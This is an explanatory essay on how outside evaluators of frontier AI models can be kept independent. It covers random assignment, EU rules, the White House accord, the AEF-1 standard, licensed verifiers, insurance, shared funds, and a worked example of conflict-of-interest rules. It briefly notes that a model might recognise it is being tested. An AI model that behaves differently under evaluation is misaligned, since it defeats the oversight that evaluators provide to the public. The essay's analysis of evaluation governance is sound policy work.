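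Evaluators could run some AI tests unannounced. The Gujarat plants knew when their auditors were coming, and could run their pollution controls harder that day, but did not know when to expect a back-check. Similarly, a second evaluator could test a released model through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer. This would not work for an unreleased model or a test that needs the safeguards switched off, and the model might still recognise the test.

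### Assigning AI evaluators at random

Random assignment is easier when many inspectors can do the same job. The Gujarat experiment began with 42 audit firms, and Italy had more than 150,000 registered accountants. The four evaluators working with OpenAI have different specialities, so Goodfire, for instance, could not simply take over METR's assessment. If only three organisations could do a particular test and one had a financial tie to the developer, only two would be left to choose from at random.

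Choosing evaluators at random, even from a pool of only three, would remove one important incentive to be lenient. Each evaluator could expect about a third of a developer's assessments whatever it reported, so a lenient report would not win it more work. But it would keep assessing the same few developers and could still become too familiar with them. Paying evaluators from a shared fund, which some proposals for AI include, would be easier to arrange than random selection because a fund can pay a few evaluators as well as it can pay many.

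Governments could enlarge the pool by accepting less experienced evaluators, but might get worse assessments. Vannutelli found that random assignment improved Italian municipalities' finances more when the auditor had greater expertise. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an inspector for more than a year when audits are complex. However, Short and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity can make inspectors less likely to report problems.

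In a small market, each evaluator may have more to lose from a damaged reputation. Duflo and colleagues think this can encourage honesty, but note that it has not done so reliably in the United States. S&P and Moody's dominated credit rating, yet both settled with the American government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025).

Choosing evaluators at random also has little effect if the developer can reject the one chosen. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. AI developers mostly admit outside evaluators voluntarily, so random assignment would need a law or a binding agreement. Even a law may not last. In December 2019, Italy's larger municipalities persuaded the national government to let them go back to choosing the heads of their audit committees.

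## Rules proposed to keep AI evaluators independent

Random assignment and shared funding work only if developers have to accept them, and most of the rules for AI evaluators are voluntary. Companies have made pledges, evaluators have written standards for themselves, and American legislators have introduced bills, few of which have passed. The European Union has binding rules, but the strictest of them covers few tests of frontier models.

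### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, notified bodies certify some AI systems, as they do medical devices. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors. Its managers and assessors must not help design or sell such systems, and it must not give advice that could compromise its judgement. These rules prevent the conflict of interest that a rival would have and stop certifiers from reviewing their own work. They exclude people who build such systems now, but not everyone who used to. The company still chooses and pays its notified body.

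Certification applies only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. A notified body may have to assess software that identifies people by their faces, or AI that forms part of a medical device. Companies that make software for sorting job applicants or judging creditworthiness assess it themselves. A frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. If a manufacturer builds a medical device around one, the notified body assesses the device and may never examine whether the model could help somebody make a weapon.

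The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow it should generally use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that these evaluators must know the subject and how to run evaluations, and must be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

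A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The second exemption makes a very strict independence rule risky. If the rule disqualified nearly everyone with the necessary skills, developers could truthfully report that they had found nobody, and their models would get no outside evaluation. The Code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

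The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and some asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The Office chose participants partly for their experience evaluating models, so some may have been advising on criteria that will later apply to them.

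How the AI Office combines the scores could matter as much as the criteria. If it marked skill and independence out of 10 and took the average, an evaluator with 9 for skill and 3 for independence would tie with one that had 6 for both. Multiplying the marks fits the problem better, because an evaluator has to both find a fault and report it. The first evaluator would then score 27 and the second 36.

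More directly, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. Such evaluators do not need the developer's money or goodwill. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes a related body of up to 60 people, appointed in June 2026, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks.

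The European Commission (2025) required candidates for this panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models when they applied and throughout their term. That excludes employees of thousands of companies that have never trained a frontier model. At least 80% of the members must also come from the EU and a few neighbouring countries, which leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of their work in the United States and Britain, so the nationality rule may keep more expertise off the panel than the independence rule does.

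The AI Office is considering embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on subjects including evaluators' qualifications, access and right to publish. The workshop may also cover waiting periods between jobs and the rotation of individual evaluators.

Rotating evaluators between companies would stop them from becoming too familiar with one company, but it could clash with developers' need for secrecy, because the obvious next assignment is at a competitor. If evaluators had to wait a year between year-long assignments, they would spend half their time waiting, and covering the same number of companies would take twice as many people.

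### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord says each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

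The board committee could protect auditors from the managers whose work they criticise. American companies already have a similar arrangement for auditing their accounts. But the directors still owe loyalty to the company, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

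The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

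The companies have promised to hire auditors by December, a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. The audits themselves have no deadline. The published commitments don't require auditors to show skill or independence, so the accord neither excludes skilled auditors nor removes any particular conflict of interest. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that earns money from selling the company's products, as Accenture does with Claude.

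The rush to find auditors may make such choices more likely. Six companies need them by the same date, and several of the best-known evaluators already do work for Anthropic or OpenAI. A large consultancy can supply staff at short notice, but a nonprofit with a few dozen researchers may not be able to.

### AEF-1

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that includes METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard covering the conditions an outside evaluation must meet to count as independent. Evaluators fill in its checklist and can publish the answers with their results, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The evaluators are therefore setting the standard for their own independence, though they also know from experience how developers restrict them.

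Much of AEF-1 concerns the evaluator's relationship with the developer. Adan and colleagues say that an evaluator must at least be able to ask a model open-ended questions, and should ideally see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over its methods and how it presents the results. These conditions protect competence as well as independence, since an evaluator that runs out of time may report a low score for a capable model.

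The clauses on conflicts of interest are looser. AEF-1 requires that the developer did not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The employment clause covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, including certain shareholdings, but disclosure does not oblige anyone to leave the team, so evaluators lose very little expertise by complying.

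In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these clauses leave large gaps. He imagines a man who helps to found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluator funded by the company's investor. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

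The general duty to disclose should cover most conflicts, but it relies on the evaluator to recognise and admit them. Specific questions make an omission harder to excuse. Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that AEF-1's employment question covers only the present, so it does not ask about a job that ended last week or one that starts next week. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

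He gives three examples. One of the evaluators in METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR helped with a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the move. Someone who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of the same model.

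Bak-Coleman found the first example in the disclosures that METR published with the study, so readers could take the conflict into account. The example is more damaging to AEF-1 than to METR, because the standard's question let METR truthfully answer "no" without mentioning the conflict. None of the three examples shows that a personal tie altered a result.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer but does not explicitly forbid control by a competitor. OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator of Anthropic's models, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares OpenAI held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now works with OpenAI, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The public record does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

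American heart doctors have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. AI evaluators could copy this rule, which keeps the member's knowledge available while limiting their influence.

Two of Bak-Coleman's objections would be much harder to fix with a questionnaire. Evaluators know that they may lose future access if they write a harsh report, and the donors who fund them may own undisclosed shares in AI companies. People involved in the forum had responded to Bak-Coleman's first article, on the evaluators' funders, by pointing him to AEF-1. But AEF-1 does not require donors to disclose their investments, so it does not address that article's main criticism.

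Adan and colleagues count an evaluator with a philanthropic grant as controlling its own resources, because the donor cannot take the money back during the funded period. They count free computing from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw it. They ask whether an evaluator can keep working after it displeases somebody, while Bak-Coleman asks whether it would want to displease its donors. An evaluator with a long grant from a shareholder would be able to keep working after displeasing that donor, but might still be reluctant to do so.

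### The forum's September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI developers. It came out on 18 September, after Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had called for this kind of evaluation. More than 200 people have signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the leaders of several evaluation organisations.

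The letter closes some of AEF-1's gaps. It proposes that no frontier AI company, whether the one under assessment or a competitor, should own or govern an embedded evaluator. It is unclear whether a minority stake, such as Anthropic's in Goodfire, counts as ownership. The letter also proposes that evaluators should have no other significant business with these companies. On a plain reading, that would exclude Accenture, and perhaps Goodfire too if its work for OpenAI's researchers counts as separate business. Excluding either firm would mean losing useful expertise, though Accenture would be easier to replace than Goodfire.

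The letter's rule on payment forbids only rewards that depend on the findings. A developer could still pay a fixed fee, and the evaluator could hope for another contract. The signatories try to address this with a separate clause on retaliation, which asks for protection against lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. They do not specify who would provide the funding.

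The letter asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts of interest but has no specific rule on their past jobs, future jobs or shares. That leaves each organisation to decide whether someone who left a developer last month can assess that developer. The signatories may have wanted to avoid shrinking a small pool of experts, but a stricter rule would also affect some of them.

The letter's clauses on access and publication go much further than the agreements developers have signed so far. Under these clauses, evaluators would have the access of a highly privileged employee, talk to staff one to one and report directly to the board. They could publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Developers could still redact intellectual property, so the publication clause might not have prevented most of Anthropic's redactions to METR's study. But it would limit how long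 redaction could delay publication. The letter also proposes that companies use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would help readers notice if one evaluator were unusually lenient.

Developers could accept these rules in principle and then refuse particular requests. GovAI therefore recommends that the two sides agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict access when the evaluators find something worrying. Evaluators cannot know in advance everything they will need, so the two sides would also have to agree on who decides on new requests.

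### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would have governments license private organisations to certify developers. The government would set a target level of safety, and the licensed verifiers would compete to check whether developers met it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued for a version that Fathom, a nonprofit, turned into model legislation.

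The argument for these verifiers is mainly about competence. Legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and they can't write rules as fast as the technology changes. A private verifier can pay more than the civil service, hire people who used to build models and revise its methods immediately. A government can also withdraw a verifier's licence for bad work, a power it lacks over purely voluntary evaluators.

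*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, describes the progress of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how the companies manage risk and report to federal overseers. A Virginia state commission is studying the idea. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multiyear trial in which the state can approve up to five verifiers.

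California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in the 2026 session. In Connecticut, certification will help a developer in court but will not protect it completely. California already has a weaker law, SB 53 of 2025, which requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks but does not require developers to use any. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California was interested in mandatory audits but lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

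The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Europe's notified bodies work under the same arrangement, and New York's vehicle inspectors became more lenient when they had more competitors nearby. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers may reduce the danger, since a regulator can watch five more closely than 50. But a developer needs only one lenient verifier. If each of the five had a 20% chance of being lenient, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was lenient would be 67%.

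Legal protection would increase the pressure. A certificate that merely reassures customers may be worth a few million dollars to a developer, while one that defeats a lawsuit after a disaster could be worth billions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A licence counteracts this pressure only if the government can tell good verification from bad. The government would be using private verifiers because it lacked expertise, but it would need some of that expertise to judge their work, as the FAA did when it delegated work to Boeing.

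### Insurance instead of certification

The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators and believe them. The evaluators would work for the insurer and gain nothing by pleasing the developer. Insurers could also hire former model builders, as long as the insurers themselves watched for bias, so the plan need not exclude much expertise.

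Relying on insurers works best for accidents that are frequent enough to price and small enough to insure. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy covers $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million. The insurer has a reason to prevent the disaster, but it would bear only 5% of the cost.

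Rare disasters also give insurers little feedback. If the risk of a disaster were 1% a year, an insurer that believed it was zero would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Throughout that time, it could undercut more careful insurers and take their customers. Developers would be free to choose the cheapest policy, so competition could weaken the standards of insurers as well as verifiers.

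Governments could reduce these problems by requiring high coverage limits and large reserves, or by covering the most extreme losses themselves. But if taxpayers cover those losses, insurers have less reason to worry about them, and someone would still have to judge whether insurers had priced the risk sensibly. Insurance also does nothing about harms for which courts would not hold the developer liable.

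### Shared funds and public overseers

With a shared fund, developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly. The cost need not be an obstacle. AISI's budget in 2025 was £66 million a year, so the six companies that signed the White House accord could pay for an organisation of that size with £11 million each a year.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes Germany's TÜV organisations as its model. These began by inspecting steam boilers, and the plan's supporters want similar institutions for AI before the first disaster. TÜV's long history shows that private inspectors can build expertise and public trust. But TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's breast implants after PIP had chosen it and while PIP was paying it. To avoid that conflict of interest, a fund for AI would have to choose the evaluators as well as pay them.

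Contributions would also have to be compulsory or fixed for years in advance. A developer that could stop contributing after a harsh report would have almost as much influence over the evaluator as one that paid it directly. American accounting firms once refused to pay for checks by their own oversight board.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body that would both accredit evaluators and fund them. Accreditation could keep out incompetent or compromised evaluators, and a public register of evaluators' ties would let outsiders check the body's decisions. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. An accrediting body that insisted on established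 methods could exclude the people who are inventing better ones. The body's own independence would also matter a great deal, since evaluators would depend on it for both approval and income.

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, much like the PCAOB. Developers' money would do less harm if a public agency set the fees and appointed the leaders than if the companies could withhold the fees or choose the board. The body could hire experienced people at industry salaries, but it would recruit from the same small pool as developers and evaluators.

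### A team of ten evaluators

Rules on individual evaluators most directly affect expertise. To compare them, suppose ten people are available to evaluate a model made by developer A, whose main rival is developer B. Four have worked for a developer, and most of the ten have some tie to one.

A loose rule would turn questions close to those in AEF-1 into a ban. It would exclude anyone who works for A or B, or who owns shares in A personally or through a spouse. A strict rule would exclude anyone who has worked or consulted for any developer in the past four years, is discussing a job with one, or owns shares in one or has a spouse or sibling who does. The adjusted rule shortens the strict rule's waiting period from four years to one and gives people time to sell their shares or end their job talks before the evaluation begins.

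| Evaluator's speciality | Tie to a developer | Loose rule | Strict rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Left A 18 months ago | In | Out | In |
| Training methods | Left A three years ago; owns A shares | Out | Out | In, after selling |
| Elicitation | Left B two years ago; owns B shares | In | Out | In, after selling |
| Models' internal workings | Left B five years ago | In | In | In |
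| Models' internal workings | Discussing a job at A | In | Out | In, after ending talks |
| Elicitation | Spouse owns A shares | Out | Out | In, after spouse sells |
| Hacking | Stopped consulting for A three months ago | In | Out | Out |
| Biological weapons | None | In | In | In |
| Statistics | None | In | In | In |
| Test design | Sister owns A shares and will not sell | In | Out | Out |
| **Number left** | | **8** | **3** | **8** |

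The loose rule keeps eight people, but four of them have a tie that the adjusted rule would exclude or end: shares in B, a possible job at A, recent consultancy for A and a sister's shares. It also excludes one of the two experts on training methods because of shares the expert might have been willing to sell.

The strict rule leaves an expert on biological weapons, a statistician and somebody who last worked for a developer five years ago. They could design a good test of whether the model helps with weapons. They would struggle to interpret A's training records, because the rule excludes both experts on training methods, and techniques have changed a great deal since the remaining member worked for a developer. A rule that also excluded anyone who had ever worked for a developer would leave only two people.

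The adjusted rule keeps as many people as the loose one, including all four who have worked for developers. These numbers depend on the invented team, but the reason for the difference applies more widely. Waiting periods are the part of the rule that excludes people with expertise, because people can sell shares and turn down jobs without losing what they know but cannot change where they worked last year.

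Selling may be difficult because shareholders in a private company often need its permission to sell, which would give the developer some control over who could evaluate it. The evaluator who ended talks with A could also resume them after writing a favourable report. To prevent that, the rule would need a waiting period after the evaluation as well as before it, and some experts might then refuse to take part.

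Evaluators could also borrow the heart doctors' rule. The hacking expert who recently consulted for A could explain to the team how A's systems work, but not help write the conclusions. Under the strict rule, however, seven people would explain the evidence and three would judge it. On training methods, the three would have to rely almost entirely on colleagues who were barred from deciding because of their conflicts of interest.
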